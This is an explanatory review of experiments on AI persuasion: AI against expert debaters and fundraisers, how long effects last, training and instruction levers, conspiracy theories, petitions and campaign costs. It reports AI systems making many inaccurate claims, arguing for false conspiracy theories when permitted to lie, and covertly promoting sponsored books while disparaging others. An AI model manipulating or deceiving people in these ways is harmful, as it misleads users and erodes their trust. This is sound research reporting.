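The AI's effect was about 13 points. Skill mattered among the humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople, but the 3.6-point gap between those groups was smaller than the gap between the debaters and the AI. The canvassers did no better than amateurs who had won a tournament, which suggests that much of what they had learned in thousands of conversations did not carry over to typing about public policy.

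A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. The best human's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two studies. The individual estimates are noisy because most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations. To allow for luck, the method pulls unusual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been as persuasive as the AI.

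Theory left open whether experts are held back by their own limits or by how far listeners will move. In this setting, the AI moved listeners further than any of the experts did, so the experts' own limits were holding them back. The results are good evidence that the AI was more persuasive than experts, but not that it was nearly irresistible. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups. About half of the opponents still did not support the proposal, even though debaters had picked the proposals because they were easy to argue for.

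### Coaching the debaters

The debaters might have lost because they had never seen how the AI argued. Human players of some board games have improved by studying programs that beat them, and the same could happen in persuasion. To test this, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see what it would have written in their place, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener. They had received no feedback on their results before then.

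Coaching made their messages 19% longer and increased the number of factual claims by 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain may not be real.

The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it (interval 2.5 to 5.7). The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses the AI's results from the first study only, while the table pools them across all three opinion studies. The debaters improved by only about 1 point, so part of the narrowing probably came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

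The course lasted only eight hours, so it shows that experts can't quickly copy what the AI does, but not what a year of practice with feedback would achieve.

### Slowing the AI down

In the other test in the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and write about as much. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

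Matching the length took some work, because language models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers reset the requested length every day to correct for earlier errors. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the AI's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the next day's request is:

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the target is an average of 51 words per message and the AI has averaged 57 over the first half of the study. The formula gives (51 − 28.5)/0.5 = 45, so the researchers would ask for 45 words per message from then on. This method matches the average length but not the length of each message. The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

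The AI's lead disappeared under these limits. Its difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the interval excludes a lead as large as the earlier one. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one (interval 2.8 to 5.5).

Even with limits on message length and speed, the AI wrote roughly a quarter more words per conversation than the coached debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs averaged 4.7. The researchers imposed both limits together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Testing an AI that wrote long messages slowly, or short ones instantly, would separate the two effects.

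### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because its speed lets it fit more information into a conversation. They measured the amount of information by counting fact-checkable claims, such as "bus fares rose by 4% last year" but not "good buses make a city pleasant". An automated system extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12.

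Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. When the researchers constrained the AI, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Its scores for being enjoyable and understanding fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human to participants.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same gain as going from 10 to 20. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI persuaders had no clear further advantage.

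This is good evidence that volume is involved, but it does not prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers never assigned anyone a number of claims to make. Persuaders who made more claims also tended to write more and may have been better prepared. The 13 averages could fall close to a line because some other factor affects both the number of claims and persuasion. The researchers did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which weakens the idea that length alone explains the result. Constraining the AI came closest to an experiment on claims, but it also changed length, speed and warmth.

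The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters also fits the explanation poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or did something else that the AI needed extra claims to match.

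In one earlier experiment, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It wrote less than its human opponents but did at least as well, which suggests an AI can match an ordinary person without writing a lot. In another, Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's success to words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the contest with experts, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, so these words can't explain its advantage there.

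We also don't know why more claims would help. Each one might make the case slightly more persuasive, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. If a long list works because one argument on it persuades the listener, someone who knew the listener well could get the same result with that argument alone.

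Accuracy mattered surprisingly little to persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75), and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had "lied or made things up".

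That is understandable, because people had little chance to check an unfamiliar statistic during a 14-minute chat and faced no consequences for getting it wrong. In the quiz experiment, people had some knowledge of their own to compare with Claude's claims, and they became more wary when the two conflicted. A persuader who needs to keep someone's trust for months may lose it by making false claims.

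### Donations to charity

The fourth study tested behaviour as well as opinions by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation.

The cause suited the human persuaders because the 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the opinion studies, and it was instructed to explain concretely what a small donation achieves.

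The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or nearly 15 pence more per person. People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had chatted about a neutral topic, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than that neutral group. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

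The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers comes from those figures. The gap of 14.7 pence is solid, but the ratio is much less certain because it divides by the canvassers' own effect, which was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

The study shows that the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, which was in doubt because earlier work had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their views. But the money was a windfall that participants had received minutes earlier, and giving away 50 pence of it is very different from signing up for a monthly donation out of one's salary. The canvassers also used an unfamiliar medium, because most canvassing is spoken and face to face.

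### The effects months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants again. In the opinion studies, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original listeners, rated the same proposals again, most of them about ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
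| Humans' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

By the following year, most of the AI's effect had gone, and the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A 14-minute conversation with the most persuasive systems available had left an average change of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which could reasonably be seen as weak. Even so, it is striking that one conversation had a detectable effect after so long. Participants who had only been polite, or had guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, would have had little reason to still report a changed view.

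The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. It might have, because psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last as long, and a rapid stream of long messages leaves little time to think of objections. The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the humans kept 5%, but both figures are too uncertain to conclude that AI persuasion lasts longer.

Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave this time. The charity keeps the first donation, so this may not matter to a fundraiser, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win lasting supporters with a single conversation.

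The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and some people did not return, although about the same share of the AI and human groups did. The follow-up also covers only one conversation per proposal. Nobody has yet tested whether weekly conversations with an AI about the same subject would renew the effect, increase it or make people tired of the conversations.

### Strangers typing for pay

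The experts lost in written conversations with strangers whom the researchers paid to take part. Participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, and the researchers excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. A voter who gets a political message from an unknown sender, by contrast, can ignore it.

The AI's lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, including groups defined by age, politics and personality, so it does not depend on one unusual group. But everyone in the study had chosen to take part, so it isn't clear how people who avoid such studies would respond.

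A bigger gap in the evidence is the effect of relationships on persuasion. The human experts couldn't draw on the trust that people have in a friend or a doctor, nor could the AI draw on the trust that a long-used assistant might build, so we can't tell from experiments with strangers which would be stronger.

The human groups also leave out obvious candidates such as experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places the typical professional well below the best humans, who he says include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The debaters were among the world's best at debating, but nobody has tested AI against people of that rank in the settings where they excel. Linch thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good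 persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world, where a persuader must first reach people who are willing to talk.

### Which contest is fair?

People who accept all of these results can still disagree about whether AI is the better persuader, because the AI was more persuasive than humans when it could write as much as it liked but only about as persuasive when its length was limited.

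On one view, the comparison that ended in a tie is the fair test, because it gave both sides about the same number of words and the same time to write them, which comes closer to comparing skill. By that standard, the AI matched very good humans but did not surpass them, and the headline result mainly shows that AI produces text quickly.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the opposite view in their conclusions and treat speed as part of the ability. A campaign that uses AI to talk with voters has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before replying, so the unconstrained version is the relevant one for predicting what will happen when people use these systems. Skill is also hard to separate from speed, since writing 294 relevant words in a second requires much more than fast typing.

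The unconstrained contest removed the AI's limits, but it was still unrealistic for the human persuaders, who could not paste text or type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner can simply paste in prepared paragraphs, with sources, in a couple of seconds. An easy follow-up experiment would let debaters paste from a file they had written themselves, which would show how much of the 4-point gap comes from composing text on the spot.

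The medium also matters. Someone can skim a 294-word message, but saying it aloud would take two minutes at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute. An AI that made speeches of that length on the telephone would probably lose its listener. In speech, both sides would have to work at close to human speed, so the tie is a better guide to spoken persuasion than the 4-point lead, unless voice gives one side an advantage that is absent in text.

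## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

The AI that beat expert persuaders also made far more fact-checkable claims than they did, but nobody controlled how many it made, so the claims may not be why it was more persuasive. Other researchers have looked for causes by training an AI differently or giving it different instructions, then measuring how much more persuasive it becomes. It also matters what the AI is trying to change, because a method that shifts opinions about a policy may be a poor way to get signatures on a petition.

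### Size, training and instructions

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with several universities. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, more than 76,000 people took part in three experiments. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers then compared people's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

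The models varied in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They also varied in post-training, which shapes how a model answers. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* gives the main estimates:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.59 points |
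| Post-training with a reward model | 2.32 points on average |
| A differently post-trained version of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 27% |
| Personalisation | Under 1 point |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 41% to 52% |

The percentages are relative. If a model with basic instructions moved people by 8 points, a 27% gain would bring it to about 10.

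More computation made models modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. An earlier study of single written messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found an even weaker effect of model size. The statistical link between size and persuasion disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Large models may therefore have an advantage partly because very small ones write badly.

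The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. None increased persuasion by as much as a point, though the AI again had only a few facts about each person.

Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the AI to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's views before making the case). Each additional factual claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were. In the later contest with experts, the gain from each claim shrank as the number of claims grew, so 100 claims should not be expected to add 30 points.

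These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions. The fact-heavy instructions led the AI to make more claims and persuade people more. But they may also have changed its tone, the order of its arguments or how confident it sounded, and any of these could have contributed to the persuasion.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

A reward model is a second AI model that scores the first one's work. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that free buses would cost too much. The chatbot drafts four replies, about fares, traffic, pensioners and a city that tried free buses. The reward model estimates how persuasive each would be and gives them, say, 41, 38, 52 and 60 points. The person sees only the highest-scoring reply, the one about the city. The process repeats at the next turn, as *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically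 persuasive* describes.

How much this helps depends on how good the scores are. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the scores have a correlation of *r* with true persuasiveness, then the expected gain from sending the highest-scoring draft is:

gain = *r* × *m* × *s*

Here *m* is how many standard deviations the best draft lies above the average. It is about 1.0 for four drafts, 1.8 for 16 and 2.3 for 64. With 16 drafts and a correlation of 0.3, the gain is about half a standard deviation. Each additional draft adds less than the one before, and even a perfect judge can only choose among the replies the chatbot has written.

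Hackenburg and colleagues combined this method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here of persuasive conversations. This made Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) puts the largest gain from post-training at 51%. Hackenburg said that the team had trained the Llama model on a laptop. The main worry is that a group with little money could build a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's ordinary one, without the company's safeguards.

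*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of different stages of training. In the experiment, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a small model on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, compared with 0.06 for a neutral text. Then training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim produced no clear further gain.

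That training used the same arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from it. The study wasn't preregistered, and GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments. The study supports the finding that training on persuasive examples works, but it is weak evidence about the limits of other methods.

### How far the line can be extended

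The estimate for computation invites extrapolation. The most persuasive set-up in the *Science* study moved people by 15.9 points, which The Decoder reports was 69.1% above the average, so the average was about 9.4. If *k* is how many times more computation a future model uses in pre-training, and nothing else changes, the line predicts:

average effect = 9.4 + 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*)

A tenfold increase gives 11.0 points and a hundredfold increase gives 12.6. If the best set-up gained as much, it would reach 17.5 points with a tenfold increase and 19.1 with a hundredfold increase.

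Suppose that listeners start at an average of 50 on the 100-point scale. To bring them all to complete agreement, the best set-up would have to gain another 34 points. On this trend, that would take more than 21 tenfold increases in computation, or over a billion trillion times as much. The 19 models covered a range of about four tenfold increases, so there is no reason to trust the line anywhere near that far.

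Even if the trend line reached the top of the scale, it would describe only what paid volunteers say about political issues, not whether the same AI could get a guard to open a door. The trend also can't continue indefinitely on a 100-point scale, and it may slow before reaching the limit, since the people who are easiest to persuade will presumably move first.

The slope also doesn't rule out a much more persuasive machine. It is an estimate of the benefit of more computation in short chats between strangers, and a later system might persuade people in some other way, such as through years of good advice. But there is no sign so far of a sudden jump. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against experts moved people by about 13 points, although the issues differed too much for a close comparison.

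### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

In the *Science* study, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across nearly half a million claims, the average accuracy score was 77 out of 100. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-up made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate, or roughly six per conversation.

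AISI says the results don't imply that lies persuade better than facts. It suggests that a model pushed to keep producing facts may use up the ones it knows well and continue with weaker material. Training a chatbot with a reward model that scores only persuasiveness also doesn't favor true claims over equally convincing false ones.

The best test of whether persuasion needs falsehood comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it. The changes in belief, on a 100-point scale, were:

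| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In every row except the third, the researchers had given the models permission to lie, and on average the truth had no consistent advantage. However, arguments against a theory did produce more very large changes. The first model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, and 7% when it argued in favor.

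Requiring accuracy cut the AI's ability to promote theories by more than half but had no significant effect on its ability to debunk them. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model limited to accurate claims had little to support them with. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the position being argued is true.

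Accuracy does not fully protect people, because true statements can mislead. For example, a model can mention that a government once ran secret experiments without saying that they had nothing to do with the theory in question, and fact-checkers would find no false sentence to flag.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, although the other three companies' models in that comparison mostly followed them.

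### How lasting are changes in conspiracy belief?

The people in those experiments were undecided, which makes them easier to persuade than committed believers. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovene version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's own account, describes an earlier study in which more than 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories explained their theory to a chatbot and gave their evidence for it. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against the theory over three rounds lasting about eight minutes. Confidence in the theories fell by 20%, and about a quarter of participants said they no longer believed them. Two months later, the doubts were as strong as right after the conversation.

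The effect on conspiracy beliefs is much more durable than the effects on political opinions. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and most of the AI's effect in the contest with experts had gone after ten. This may be because a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, so someone who learns why they are wrong may have no reason to believe the theory again. Opinions on tax or immigration also depend on values and on a steady supply of news. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

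The same method works less well on recent events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports two experiments with 1,514 American adults, one days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced people's confidence in their conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with chatting about cats and dogs. When little evidence was available, it relied more on warnings against jumping to conclusions.

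Beliefs that an AI has created can also be reversed. After the AI had argued for a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. With the first model in the table, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to know that a person had been misled.

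### Candidates and books

How far people move depends heavily on how settled their views are. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), tested this with elections. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous elections.

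In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that sceptics of a less partisan ballot measure in the United States moved by nearly 15 points. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump, while fewer had firm views on the measure.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". The scale measures preference, so someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes the same way. Only people close to the middle are likely to change sides.

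People's choice of book is even less settled. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a title from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
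| Chatbot that listed them first in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Chatting instead of searching made little difference unless the chatbot was promoting sponsored books. Labeling those books as sponsored had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the labels didn't show which of the chatbot's remarks were sales talk. When the chatbot tried to hide its promotion, so many people suspected nothing or named the wrong books that the average detection score was under 10%.

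The chatbot's influence may have come partly from disparaging the other books. It added warnings to its descriptions of them or gave them only a flat sentence or two, and users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. The researchers didn't control when the chatbot did this, so they can't be sure that it caused those choices.

These numbers are much larger than those in the political experiments, but the decision was also much easier to influence, because participants had no prior reason to favor one unfamiliar novel over another. When offered a dollar in place of their book, most people in every group took the dollar. People who had talked with the promotional chatbot kept their books about as often as the rest, which Salvi and colleagues read as a sign of genuine conviction, but it could equally mean that nobody cared much about their choice.

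### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the methods that change opinions also change behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig farming and child poverty. To sign, participants entered a name and an email address on a website.

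Talking with the AI increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants also gave the petition's sponsor an extra 4.9% of their bonus. That is far less than the 21 pence in the pound that an AI raised in the contest with professional canvassers, but that AI was asking for money rather than signatures.

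The second experiment compared eight strategies. Surprisingly, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition but the worst way to get them to sign it, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping them plan exactly when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely from a combination of strategies gained 23.7.

Two imaginary participants show how this can happen. Ann strongly supports the petition but has never got round to signing it, and Ben opposes it. After the conversation, Ann signs with her opinion unchanged, while Ben opposes the petition less but still doesn't sign. An opinion survey would detect only the effect on Ben, and a count of signatures would detect only the effect on Ann. In the actual results, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures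 came mostly from people who had. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions changed less because they had no room to move up the scale, and concluded that this was not the explanation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (*r* = 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across the eight strategies). This is limited evidence, because with only 15 points a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the interval is wider. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The information strategy's poor result is more convincing because the researchers assigned that strategy at random.

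In the conspiracy experiments, too, changes in belief did not always lead to changes in action. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory. When the AI had argued against the theory, far fewer people said they would share a post supporting it. Arguing for the theory had little effect on sharing, even with models that had raised private belief by 20 points. People may believe something on thin evidence and still not want to be seen repeating it.

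These actions all required little of the participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants were already at their screens and paid to be there. The experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain for decisions with larger consequences, such as changing jobs, refusing a vaccine or breaking a rule at work.

### Facts, volume or trust

When fact-heavy conversations change people's opinions, they may be responding to the content of the facts, the number of facts, or the impression that the speaker is an expert.

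*Just the Facts* (2026) asked people who had become less sure of a conspiracy theory what had persuaded them. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and crediting good evidence is more flattering than saying the AI sounded clever.

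Two experimental results also count against the explanation that AI persuades through sheer volume of information. In the tests on recent events, some participants read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information instead of talking with the chatbot, and the chatbot was five to seven times as effective. Facts were evidently more persuasive when the chatbot used them to respond to what the person had said, though the conversation may also have held people's attention better. And when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate arguments, its conversations contained nearly as many checkable claims about the theory as before (an average of 12.0, down from 12.6), but it became much worse at promoting theories. The content of the claims must have mattered, even if people couldn't tell which were true.

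Trust matters too, at least when people know little about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions, doing no better than chance, and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant for about a minute. Assistants that had been helpful before moved people's confidence about 31 points further than unhelpful ones, and they were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong. The experiment was small, but the assistant's record probably explains much of the effect, since a minute leaves little time to present evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues likewise found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions.

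An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a conversation at a time:

| Change | If content matters | If volume matters | If trust matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace half the relevant claims with true but irrelevant ones | Weaker effect | No change | No change |
| Keep only the five most relevant claims | Little change | Weaker effect | Little change |
| Say that the same claims come from an unreliable source | Little change | Little change | Weaker effect |

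Real listeners would probably show a mixture, since people reasonably give more weight to a fact when they trust its source, so researchers would need to test the changes together as well as separately. They would also need to offer participants something to sign or pay for, because the petition results suggest that an explanation that holds for opinions may not hold for actions.

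## Evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Researchers can pay people to talk with an AI, but a campaign, a charity or a foreign government has to find people willing to listen. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than every expert in a study and still have very little effect on a country's politics.

### From one conversation to a population

A simple formula links the effect of one conversation to the effect on a whole population:

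average lasting effect = *r* × *e* × *d* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

Here *r* is the share of the population that the persuader reaches, *e* is the share of those people who engage, *d* is the average effect immediately after a conversation, *s* is the share of that effect that lasts, and *c* is the share that rival messages cancel. Because the formula multiplies its terms, one very small term makes the result small.

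The best-known figure for *e* comes from an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Huxiu's *AI的说服,靠的不是懂你,是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 *Science* news feature, reports that Yale researchers offered 8,000 people a dollar to talk with an AI about politics and only 73 did. The original source, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), reports that 8,253 people saw the advertisement, 102 of them wrote to the chatbot, and 73 wrote at least two messages.

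Suppose a campaign approaches 8,000 people and 73 of them (0.9%) talk with an AI as persuasive as the one that beat the experts, whose effect was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points months later. Suppose also that no rival replies. Across everyone the campaign approached, the average effects are:

- straight after the conversations: 0.0091 × 12.9 = 0.12 points
- months later: 0.0091 × 1.9 = 0.02 points

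If the campaign reached only half the population and rival messages cancelled half of the remaining effect, the lasting effect on the population would be about 0.004 points.

Some of these assumptions overstate the AI's effect. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. The advertisement also came from a university, which probably attracted more people than a political campaign would have. But a voter who talks with an AI the day before an election only has to stay persuaded for a day, so the larger figure is more accurate in that case. The formula also leaves out repeated conversations and people telling their friends what they heard.

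The result depends most on how the persuader reaches people. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, who came to talk without being recruited by advertisements. If someone slanted an assistant's answers on a political question, nearly everyone who asked it that question would engage. With *e* close to 100%, the same formula gives average effects near 12.9 and 1.9 points among those users, about a hundred times larger than in the advertising example. This assumption is generous, because someone who asks a quick question does not get 14 minutes of one-sided argument. But the calculation suggests that controlling a popular assistant would help a persuader far more than having a better chatbot that people haven't chosen to use.

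### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues ran their advertisement to find out whether chatbots could persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. They first compared how persuasive the two were when people had to pay attention, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

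A second experiment covered three issues and replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than the advertisements. This is hard to reconcile with the election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in which a chatbot had several times the effect of a typical advertisement. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, as good canvassers do, but later research found that including many facts works better. Their second chatbot wrote only 281 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the AI in the contest with experts wrote in an average message. A current model with better instructions would probably have a larger effect.

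They then estimated what it would cost to gain one supporter who was still persuaded weeks later:

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
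| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the YouTube advertisement, $0.05 divided by 0.0005 is $100.

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted for real life. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's experimental effect would survive when nobody had to pay attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which cut the video's effect from 5 points to 0.05, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, the cost of persuading a voter by video falls from $100 to about $7. If the chatbots also lost 86% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per voter. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. Chen and colleagues used the $50 per thousand viewings that campaign staff reported from the 2024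 election, whereas Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10.

There is some reason to treat the two methods differently, since a person typing replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But a hundredfold difference is hard to defend as a best guess, and Chen and colleagues list it among the limitations of their study. Simon cites the comparison as a sign that persuasion is now, in theory, "dirt cheap". It is safer to conclude that the conversation itself costs about five cents of computing and that nearly all the money is spent on getting someone to start it.

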